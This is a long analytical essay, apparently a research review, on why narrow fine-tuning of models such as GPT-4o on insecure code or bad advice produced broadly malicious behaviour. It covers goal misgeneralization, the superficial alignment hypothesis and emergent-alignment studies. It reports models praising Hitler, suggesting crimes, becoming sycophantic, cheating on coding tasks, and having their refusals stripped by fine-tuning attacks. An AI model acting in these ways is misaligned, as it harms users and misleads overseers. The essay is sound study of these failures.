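Referee 2 also thought that goal misgeneralization could account for the result. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended, and then pursues it in new situations. The referee suggested that the model had inferred a hidden objective from the code and carried it over to ordinary conversation.

The researchers accepted that the broad misalignment was related to goal misgeneralization, but doubted that their models had anything as definite as a goal, because the bad answers were too varied and many seemed to serve no purpose. In one test, it made no important difference whether the prompt said the model would gain or lose points. They added that most earlier work on goal misgeneralization had used systems very different from language models.

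Even if Referee 2 was right about the mechanism, knowing it would not have helped much in predicting the result. Someone who knew about goal misgeneralization could have predicted that the model might learn something other than "write insecure code when asked for code." But the hidden objective could have been to finish quickly, or to write the kind of code found in bad tutorials, and neither would lead a model to praise Hitler.

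The referee also asked about unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for example to protect copyright or privacy. The researchers drafted a paragraph noting that such attempts have often had broader consequences than intended, but left it out of the paper because they thought it would add more speculation than clarity. Unlearning is a precedent for narrow training with wide side effects, though those effects mostly concern what a model knows or can do.

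Arditi's work supports a better argument than the one Referee 2 made. If a single direction governs refusal across many topics, perhaps another governs whether the model behaves maliciously, and training on one kind of malicious act could shift the model along that direction on every topic. A reader in 2024 could have reached this idea by analogy. Later studies did find internal directions and features that increase or reduce emergent misalignment, as the researchers told the referees.

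To predict broad misalignment from the work on refusals, a reader would also have had to guess that training on insecure code would shift the model along a similarly general direction. The training could just as well have changed something much narrower, such as how the model writes Python. The work on refusals didn't settle this, because its training examples showed a model openly agreeing to do something harmful at a user's request, whereas the insecure-code examples showed a model quietly harming a user who had asked for ordinary help.

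## Why did broad helpfulness seem natural and broad malice strange?

Before February 2025, nobody seems to have explained in print why helpfulness learned from a small dataset should generalize broadly when malice would not. But reactions to the insecure-code result, along with older arguments about how AI systems generalize, suggest five assumptions that would lead a sensible person to expect this difference. Some were well supported at the time, but others were already doubtful.

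### Many tasks against one

Instruction-tuning datasets usually cover many kinds of tasks because their designers want the model to handle tasks they left out. The insecure-code dataset covers only one. Developers who fine-tune a model on a single task normally want its behavior to change only on that task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the intuition: "A narrow lesson producing a narrow change would need no explanation."

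This explanation is a reconstruction, since nobody on record gave it as a reason for predicting a narrow effect, but it fit the Super-NaturalInstructions results, where adding tasks helped far more than adding examples.

But those experiments measured how well a model learns a general skill, not how far a change can spread. Training on a single task may teach broad competence poorly and still shift something that affects every answer. Hewitt's team had shown this with their Python snippets, but the paper was recent, and a researcher who hadn't read it had little reason to doubt the intuition.

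The intuition that the effect would be narrow was also right about most of the models in a later test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. They report that it appeared late, after a model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so stopping training earlier could avoid it. Betley's team had seen misaligned answers and insecure code increase together, so the timing may depend on the model.

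### Abilities and values

Instruction tuning can seem to just teach a model to use abilities it already has. GPT-3 could already write a story, and it mainly had to learn to write one when asked. Malice seems different because it concerns the model's goals, and a preference for insecure code doesn't obviously imply a preference for evil people as dinner guests. InstructGPT fit this view because it became much more likely to do what people asked but didn't become reliably nicer.

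This is also a reconstruction, but it resembles one side of a real dispute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI risk, argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He observed that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Those lessons work everywhere because they share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies to any bag of apples. So a system that trains on enough tasks tends to become generally competent.

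Soares calls what the system then does with its competence a "free parameter." In his view, a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, and nothing pulls it towards its developers' goals as strongly as it is pulled towards competence. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that reproduced, but it gave them hunger and a liking for sex rather than a concern for reproduction itself. Once their descendants were intelligent enough, they invented condoms. He expected something similar from AI, with good behavior that seems reliable in training but fails when the system's abilities increase sharply.

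*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports the same view. It argues that neural network training favors simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values. On this account, the main obstacle isn't that the AI gets confused about what its supervisors want.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the reverse in 2024. According to one forum commentator who credits the idea to him, it is easier to get an AI to value what people value than to make it capable enough to achieve those things. The commentator says it is also easier for the AI to apply its values to a new kind of situation than to go from helping AI researchers to replacing them.

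Soares's argument does not apply to GPT-4o, because he limited it to systems capable enough to master fields like bioengineering largely by themselves. He also said in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way. If we extend the argument to ordinary fine-tuning, it fits the results only in part. Instruction following did spread easily, and GPT-4o's good behavior was shallow enough for 6,000 examples to disrupt. But a leap in ability did not cause this disruption, since the model's knowledge had slightly declined. Datasets of bad code and bad advice also all produced recognizably villainous behavior. If nothing pulls a model's goals in any particular direction, these different kinds of bad training should have produced miscellaneous goals.

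Someone who agreed with Millidge could have argued for either outcome. If models readily apply their values to new situations, GPT-4o should have applied its existing good values when answering a bored user, even if it wrote insecure code. But such a model might also pick up bad values from bad data and apply them just as widely, which is close to predicting emergent misalignment.

Soares argued that good values won't carry over by themselves to situations where an AI is far more capable. That doesn't imply that a change to a model's values will stay confined to the behavior where it began.

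Steven Byrnes's review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it. Insecure-code training doesn't fit either set of assumptions well, because people controlled every training example but chose examples of insecure code.

### A bug is not a motive

Programmers often write insecure code without wishing anyone harm, so people naturally attribute it to incompetence, and being bad at coding doesn't lead people to admire Hitler. Wang and colleagues explain the surprise in roughly this way, saying that people describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil," which are different concepts. The *Nature* referee who found the result very surprising gave much the same reason.

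The assumption was reasonable for someone who had only heard the phrase "insecure code," but less so for anyone who had read the dataset. Code that works but exposes the user to attack is about the worst answer the assistant could give a novice who plans to run it. A member of Betley's team later described online what else the assistant could have done. It could have been rude, and the user would have gone to another chatbot, or it could have written a program that plainly failed, which would have wasted some time.

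However, broad misalignment doesn't seem to require such sinister training examples. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, math and car maintenance, and each dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly.

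A person who gives wrong advice about cars may just be ignorant. GPT-4o presumably knows the right answer to most such questions, so learning to give the wrong one may be closer to learning to mislead people. Consistent with this, training on answers that were wrong in subtle, technical ways caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonish ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. But part of that difference may come from the grading, because the cartoonish datasets led to more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent.

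There is also more general evidence that written descriptions are a poor guide to how training generalizes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values such as honesty and measured how the models' adherence to other values changed. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much training on one affected the other.

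### Old training should hold where the new data is silent

Evans said he would have expected the model to stay helpful, honest and harmless on ordinary prompts. The insecure-code data contains nothing about boredom or marriage, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to handle such conversations, so there seemed to be no reason for that earlier training to stop working.

This assumption had the most direct evidence against it of the five, because the fine-tuning attacks of 2023 had already weakened refusals on topics outside the new data. Still, supposing that fine-tuning could also undo the model's ordinary good behavior was a further step.

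Later results suggest that earlier training sometimes protects a model, depending on how the new training works. Safety training gave GPT-4o little protection against training on ready-made bad examples, but Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the bad ones. The safety-trained version ended up substantially less misaligned than a version without safety training.

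The researchers suspect that a model's starting behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. That seems plausible, because a grader can only reward what the model produces, and a well-behaved model rarely produces anything malicious. When a model is trained on ready-made bad examples, it doesn't have to produce them first. Evans's expectation might therefore have been more accurate if his team had used reinforcement learning.

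### A misaligned model should be alien

Soares's evolutionary analogy suggests that a misaligned AI should care about odd by-products of its training. People who use contraception care about things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sex and good food, but they haven't turned against reproduction itself. By the same reasoning, it would be strange for a misaligned AI to want the exact opposite of what its developers wanted.

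Others shared this view. The forum participant who felt that emergent misalignment confirmed an old prediction had imagined a model that wants to tamper with its own reward, or one that tries very hard to predict the next token "in some platonic way."

For many systems, it was reasonable to expect bad behavior to look alien rather than villainous. An AI that learns a video game from its score alone has no access to human ideas of good and evil, so there is no reason to expect its mistakes to resemble a villain's. But language models first learn to predict human writing, which contains many villains and very few convincing depictions of alien minds. By 2025, researchers knew that these models could write a villain's lines on request. The expectation of alien behavior seems to have come from thinking about AI in general, and few people had updated it for models trained on text.

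The experiments may also make the misalignment look more human than it is. The researchers asked about subjects like dinner guests and quick money, and graded the answers for recognizable harm. If the model had also acquired a preference unlike any human one, they would probably have missed it.

### Undoing the damage

Most of these assumptions imply that bad behavior shouldn't spread the way helpfulness does. The natural test is to train a model on good behavior in one narrow area and see whether that behavior spreads.

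Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure-code examples and trained it further on secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent after 35 small training steps, or about 120 examples by their count, though a summary table in the same paper says 200. Training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5 percent. OpenAI concluded that alignment "also generalizes strongly."

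OpenAI had already put far more work into making GPT-4o well behaved, so the 120 good examples only had to bring back behavior that was probably still easy to recover. Comparing them with the 6,000 bad examples therefore doesn't show that goodness spreads fifty times more easily. The recovery was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. Training on health advice mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading, but the model that recovered this way remained more likely to write the insecure code that had caused the problem than the one that recovered through secure code.

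The team also mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of fixed size. With code, making 75 percent of the examples insecure was enough to cause mild misalignment. With health advice, 25 percent bad answers was enough, even though those answers were only subtly wrong.

The tipping point clearly differs between the two domains, which suggests that good and bad examples don't simply cancel out. The reason for the difference is unknown. Bad health advice may be stronger evidence of ill will than a flaw in a Python function, or the researchers' methods for generating the two datasets may be responsible. The researchers also warn that 25 percent is not a safe limit, because earlier work on data poisoning has changed models' behavior with much smaller fractions.

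### Why good effects are hard to see

Betley's team had tried narrow training on good behavior from the start, since they trained one of their control models on secure code. That model showed no broad improvement, but it had little room to improve because the original GPT-4o already gave almost no misaligned answers.

Part of the reason broad helpfulness seemed so familiar is that researchers were looking for it in models with a lot of room to improve. The base models in the early instruction-tuning studies were terrible at answering requests, so even a small push towards helpfulness raised their scores a lot. A model that already behaves well in 99.9 percent of its answers can improve by only a tenth of a percentage point, though it can get much worse. Because of this ceiling effect, a good influence as strong as the bad one from insecure code would be practically invisible.

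Liu and colleagues correct for this by measuring the change as a share of the largest change possible. Let a be the original model's score on some value, between 0 and 1, and let a′ be its score after training on a different value. If the score went up, the effect is (a′ − a) / (1 − a). If it went down, the effect is (a′ − a) / a. A rise of only 0.01, from 0.98 to 0.99, closes half of the remaining gap, so the effect is 0.5. Close to the ceiling, however, a little random noise can also look like a big effect.

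The other solution is to start with a badly behaved model. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, gave a small base model, Mistral-7B, some instruction tuning but no safety training. More than 90 percent of its responses to a test set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 500 ordinary helpful responses and 500 good responses to harmful requests of one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. To make the test stricter, they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation, and later tested the models on the excluded subjects.

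All eight models improved broadly, including on the missing subjects. Even the weakest gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the model they all started from.

That looks like the opposite of emergent misalignment, and the researchers call it "emergent alignment." But the test mostly measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so much of the effect may be refusal spreading from one topic to others, which is closer to the opposite of jailbreaking than of emergent misalignment. Arditi found a single internal direction for refusal, so one would expect refusal to spread this way.

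A second test in the same study is harder to explain as refusal. The researchers wrote four sets of ethical principles, and another model revised each model's training answers to follow one of them. After training, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with general statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, tended to agree more with utilitarian statements, and models trained on Kantian answers did the reverse. So training on 500 answers about harassment could shift a model's stated views on whether moral rules allow exceptions. The virtue-ethics version was less informative because the starting model already agreed with most statements of that kind, which was another ceiling effect.

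### Training a strong model on good traits

Mistral-7B is a small and rather old model, but a team at OpenAI tried something similar on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that got the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and clearly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

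Their narrowest version used only conversations about health, but it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Four of the published results show how much the ceiling matters. The last column applies the formula from Liu and colleagues to the scores, which run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
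| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.043 | 72% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.068 | 17% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 31% |

The coding result has by far the largest raw gain, while scores on the alignment questions hardly changed. The order changes completely when the results are ranked by share of the gap instead. The gain on general misalignment, measured with the same family of questions as the insecure-code study, could easily be chance.

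This is the best evidence that good behavior can spread from one subject to others in a strong model, though it only roughly parallels the insecure-code experiment. Questions of honesty and risk come up openly in conversations about health, but not in a function that copies files. The health training also ran longer and used rewards instead of fixed examples.

In one control, the team trained another model on the same broad set of conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, whereas rewarding the good traits had improved results on seven. So it was partly right to distinguish helpfulness from values, since making a model more helpful did not make it more honest or less misaligned, but it was wrong to expect values to spread less than helpfulness does.

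Greater caution explains some of the gains but not all. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chat. Counting only cases where neither model refused, the model with the added training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behavior would survive bad training. They fine-tuned models to give harmful medical advice, much as others had done to cause emergent misalignment. A model from before the reinforcement learning lost 0.36 on the general misalignment score, while the one that had trained on good traits lost only 0.08. Both became worse at medicine, but the second model's damage stayed mostly within medicine, as Evans's assumption would predict. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so the protection might come from that stage in general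 and have little to do with the good traits.

### When good training does nothing, or something else

Training on good behavior doesn't always generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories, news articles and other documents about AIs that choose to behave well. It trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose to behave badly. Both copies then received further training in reasoning, but no safety training.

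On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. On more realistic tests the difference mostly vanished, and on one benchmark of concern for human well-being the copy trained on the bad stories did better. Neither the good stories nor the bad ones had much effect beyond the multiple-choice questions. This may be because the documents described what other AIs did, whereas the insecure-code dataset consists of the model's own replies to users. The later training could also have erased the effect.

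Good training can also have effects that nobody intended. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for each of 15 values from existing collections of paired responses. They trained eight models to prefer the response that expressed the chosen value, then also told the models to express it. Values like empathy and honesty made the models refuse harmful requests more often, even though the examples didn't come only from safety data. Creativity, which sounds harmless, reduced refusals by more than violence or deception did.

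Training on each of the 15 values also made the models more validating towards users, which the researchers regard as a step towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Even deception and violence had this effect, so it probably comes more from the shared source of the training data than from the goodness of any particular value.

The same study offers some support for the idea that earlier training persists. When the researchers trained finished chat models towards deception, the models' essays on political topics mostly expressed transparency and accountability instead. But these models refused fewer harmful requests, so the training had changed something. The deception dataset also had 1,780 examples, less than a third as many as Betley's team used.

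Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work both Arora and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe, found a clearer case of a good trait with bad effects. They trained several models to be warmer and more empathetic, and the models became more sycophantic, made more factual errors, and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's suggestion that a model ties all good things together, because then a kinder model should also have become more truthful.

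## What did the superficial alignment hypothesis imply about insecure code?

The superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known general claim about what fine-tuning does to a language model, appeared in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining," and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." In early 2025, a researcher who accepted this could have argued that insecure-code training would cause broad misalignment or that it wouldn't, depending on how they interpreted "subdistribution" and "formats."

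Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They used "alignment" to mean everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant, mainly instruction tuning and RLHF, and not good values in particular. They also drew a testable corollary that if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

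### A thousand examples

The team made LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment," by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any RLHF. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They deliberately varied the prompts but kept every response in the style of a helpful AI assistant.

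Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer as better or about as good in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard, and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57 percent of the time. But LIMA tended to beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so a much bigger dataset had not produced a better assistant.

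A model trained on a few examples could also answer many requests unlike those in its training. The researchers rated its answers to 20 such requests, including one for a stand-up routine mocking a power company, and found 45 percent excellent and 20 percent failures. In a general sample of 50 answers, half were excellent and 12 percent were failures.

LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and in tests with longer conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 sample dialogues to the training set, the model failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so LIMA must have learned most of that ability in pretraining.

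Safety improved less reliably. LIMA's training set included 13 responses that partly or fully declined a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

In separate tests on a smaller model, the variety of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions produced better answers than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all explain how to do something. Increasing the Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not clearly improve the answers. A reader relying on these tests would have expected 6,000 requests for short Python programs to be a poor way to change a model's general behavior.

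### What a thousand examples did not teach

One critic objected that the LIMA researchers had run none of the usual benchmark tests. In a follow-up, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, the critic noted that the corollary doesn't define how good a "sufficiently" tuned model has to be, so responding safely 80 percent of the time might count.

The critic also argued that because harmful and dishonest people wrote some of the pretraining text, a base model gives some probability to answers like theirs. A small set of good examples doesn't rule these people out, because a deceptive person would also give good answers until something triggered the bad behavior. This came fairly close to anticipating emergent misalignment, since on this view the model already contains malice. But the critic worried that good examples would fail to remove the malice, and did not predict that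 bad code would bring it out.

To supply the missing benchmarks, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. Under this rule, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy does not level off after a small dataset.

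They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers to math and multi-step questions by type of mistake. Style and format errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. So the hypothesis was about right for style but wrong for reasoning.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems, and the math copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time. This seriously weakens the original evidence, which came from comparisons of this kind. On the multi-step questions, though, GPT-4o usually preferred the more accurate model, so such comparisons don't always favor style over accuracy.

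Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification." Nathan Lambert, who writes about language model training, reached a similar conclusion in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, and that most training after pretraining works by "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model." But he denies that the effects are superficial, because a base model trained with reinforcement learning on math problems can learn to reason at length and do better on other reasoning tests.

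This dispute is mainly about skills, and GPT-4o needed no new skill to praise Hitler or recommend sleeping pills. Lambert's account may even help explain these responses. Developers try to amplify valuable behaviors, but on his account training could also amplify harmful ones. For insecure code, it matters more whether a small dataset can change a model's good behavior.

### How shallow is safe behavior?

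*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their chat versions token by token. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. The tokens that differed were mainly stylistic, and the researchers counted safety disclaimers as stylistic along with transitional words. The differences were concentrated near the start of a response.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of a chat model's improvement is superficial in this sense. A language model processes its input x through many layers to produce a list of numbers f(x). A final layer W turns that list into a score for each possible next token, W·f(x). The researchers kept the base model's f fixed and changed only the final layer, to W + ΔW. They trained ΔW so that the modified model's token probabilities matched the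 chat model's as closely as possible. This can change which tokens the model chooses, but not how it computes f(x).

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Math problems solved | Harmfulness score (0 is best) | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Base model trained on LIMA data | 5.8% | 0.84 | 42% |
| Base model with a new final layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 66% |
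| Finished chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 68% |

The new final layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on the safety and toxicity tests. It reproduced 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness and 58 percent of the gain in math, averaged over two sizes of Llama-2. In one math problem, the altered model copied the chat model's orderly steps but added wrong, giving $894 instead of $694.

The LIMA data made the base model more harmful on this test. It probably taught the model to answer questions directly, including harmful ones, and its 13 examples of refusal were too few to counteract that. So a dataset meant to teach a helpful style also changed how the model handled dangerous requests.

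Fine-tuning attacks had already shown that this sort of safe behavior is easy to remove. Chen and colleagues found it is also easy to restore. Attaching their new final layer to a compromised model recovered 88 percent of the lost effect.

However, Chen and colleagues' safety test mainly shows whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the jailbroken GPT-4o complied with them without becoming broadly misaligned. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the habit of giving a bored user decent suggestions is just as shallow. A researcher could reasonably have guessed that it was, but that guess would have gone beyond the result.

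### A definition in bits

By 2026, people had defended the hypothesis with evidence that developers can adapt a model with few examples, by changing few weights, or with just a well-designed prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed one definition to cover all three kinds of evidence. They used algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

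In their definition, a task T consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In their example, the task is grade-school math. One input is "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the answer "five" scores 1, while a wrong answer scores 0. A program's score is its average over all the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

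C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90 percent of such problems from scratch would need to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights, written θ, without counting them towards its length, it might need only a few worked examples to put in the prompt. The length of the shortest program of this kind is the conditional complexity, C(T at δ | θ).

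The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but have low conditional complexity. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the conditional complexity, so the researchers looked for short programs. Some contained a compressed prompt, others contained compressed training data, and the longest contained a set of extra weights.

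Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality score. The best results on following detailed instructions required slightly over a megabyte, still far less than the terabytes used in pretraining.

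The new definition answers some of the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that performance keeps improving with more data, but this is compatible with the hypothesis under the new definition, because a short program can be enough to reach 72 percent even if reaching 95 percent takes a long one. Chen and colleagues had counted only changes to the final layer as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining this layer gives neither short programs nor high accuracy in math, so the poor math results don't prove that the necessary change is large.

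The new version is still vague because the researchers decline to specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They also can't measure how complex a task is without a pretrained model. They write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety, so the new version doesn't specifically address a model's values.

Still, it is easy to apply to the insecure-code experiment. Suppose the task is to give misaligned answers to at least 20 percent of the team's eight main questions. GPT-4o could do this after training on 6,000 examples, so the examples and the training code together make up one program that performs the task. A program that only instructs the model to act evil would presumably be much shorter. The conditional complexity is therefore low, as the hypothesis suggests it should be, but it is also low for answering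 every question in limericks.

The definition also scores a program only on the given task. If two fine-tuned models write equally insecure code, they get the same score on the coding task, even if one is pleasant in conversation and the other recommends drinking antifreeze. We therefore can't use the definition to predict which one to expect.

### What the two words allow

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible text. When a user says they are bored, a base model's distribution of replies includes suggestions for hobbies, sarcasm and dangerous advice, because people have written all of these. A subdistribution is one part of that distribution. If "subdistribution" is the important word in the hypothesis, alignment selects a kind of behavior that the base model can already produce.

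"Formats" suggests a narrower claim about features such as numbered lists, polite openings or answer length. If this is the important word, alignment changes only how a response looks.

The LIMA paper supports both interpretations. It often uses the phrase "style or format," and the formats it sorts prompts into are categories such as advice or letter writing. But its training data also includes 13 responses that decline harmful requests, such as one for help drugging a dog, and whether to help is a separate question from how to lay out the answer.

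The definition has no obvious place for values either. It assigns knowledge and capabilities to pretraining, and formats to alignment. A small dataset should barely affect a model's values if they belong with its capabilities, but could replace them if they belong with formats.

### If alignment selects a behavior

If the hypothesis means that fine-tuning selects among behaviors learned in pretraining, then GPT-4o's good behavior was one of many possibilities, and OpenAI's training had made it the default. Training on insecure code could make a worse behavior the default instead. A small dataset would be enough, because the model wouldn't have to learn anything new. The new behavior might well appear outside coding, since the hypothesis is about interactions with users in general. The idea that training selects a persona is a more specific version of this reading.

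Several later findings fit the selection reading. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the insecure-code study. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed their test questions inside a programming task. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the same base model trained on secure code. So emergent misalignment doesn't require the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as web code that displays "join my cult," could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

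Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the pretrained model's activations on a test question could predict how aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* goes further by changing the activations along a small set of internal directions that were present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without that training produced rates of up to 45.4 percent.

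If the behavior is already available, a prompt might also bring it out. Betley's team failed to do this with insecure code, but *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can make some models broadly misaligned. The examples have to appear as behavior for the model to continue; they have much less effect when presented as evidence to consult.

These findings are good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already had. But nearly all of them came after researchers had been surprised, and they don't show that the selection reading predicted broad misalignment. A model can also select different behaviors for different requests, as Hewitt's poetry-trained model did.

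### If fine-tuning teaches only format

If the hypothesis is about format, training on insecure code should change the code a model writes and little else. The model might answer too many questions in Python, but it should still name decent people when asked whom it would invite to dinner. This reading was common. Raghavendra and colleagues restated the hypothesis as a claim about style and format, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still summarizes it as the view that alignment mainly changes "output style rather than core capabilities."

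Response-tuning experiments gave this reading some support, because a model that never sees an instruction in training can learn little beyond what an answer looks like. The chess-trained model had also learned a format much too strongly.

The original controls contradict the format reading, though, if it is taken literally. The secure and insecure datasets share a format, so the two models should have behaved alike, but only the model trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned.

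Format affects the strength of the misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful datasets in a new format while trying to keep the content the same. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that return it, and insecure code into a conversation about how to write the program. The code versions caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than the advice and chat versions, which look more like the test questions.

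The content may also have changed slightly. In one example, the original response is just a function that checks web addresses too loosely. In the rewritten conversation, the assistant also assures the user that a safer check would be "unnecessary fussiness." That makes the bad intention plainer, so part of the difference may come from what the assistant says rather than from the format.

Changing the format of the test questions avoids this problem, because the training data stays the same. Betley and colleagues found that every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python strings, including some models that had seemed fine on the ordinary questions. Format seems to influence where the misalignment appears, but it can't be what makes the answers malicious.

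The format reading gives a reason to expect values to stay the same only if "format" has a narrow meaning. If the word covers any general manner of responding, then quietly harming the user is also a format, and insecure code teaches it. This definition lets the format reading account for broad misalignment, but it also removes the difference between the format reading and the selection reading.

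### Cheap to change, but in which direction?

The hypothesis does fairly well at predicting how much data it takes to change a model's behavior. It implies that a small dataset can change a base model's behavior a great deal, which suggests that another small dataset could change it again. Someone who believed that good behavior was shallow had little reason to be surprised that 6,000 examples of insecure code disrupted it, or that OpenAI could largely restore it with far fewer examples.

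The hypothesis doesn't predict which way the model's behavior will change, because many behaviors in the pretraining text are compatible with writing bad code. Insecure code could have made GPT-4o write like a careless student or a bored forum user. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for something close to the forum user. In its experiment, an unmodified GPT-4o guessed whether a person or a language model had written various responses, and it was far more likely to attribute the insecure-code model's responses to a person. The paper argues that the training had damaged the model's restraint without making it malicious.

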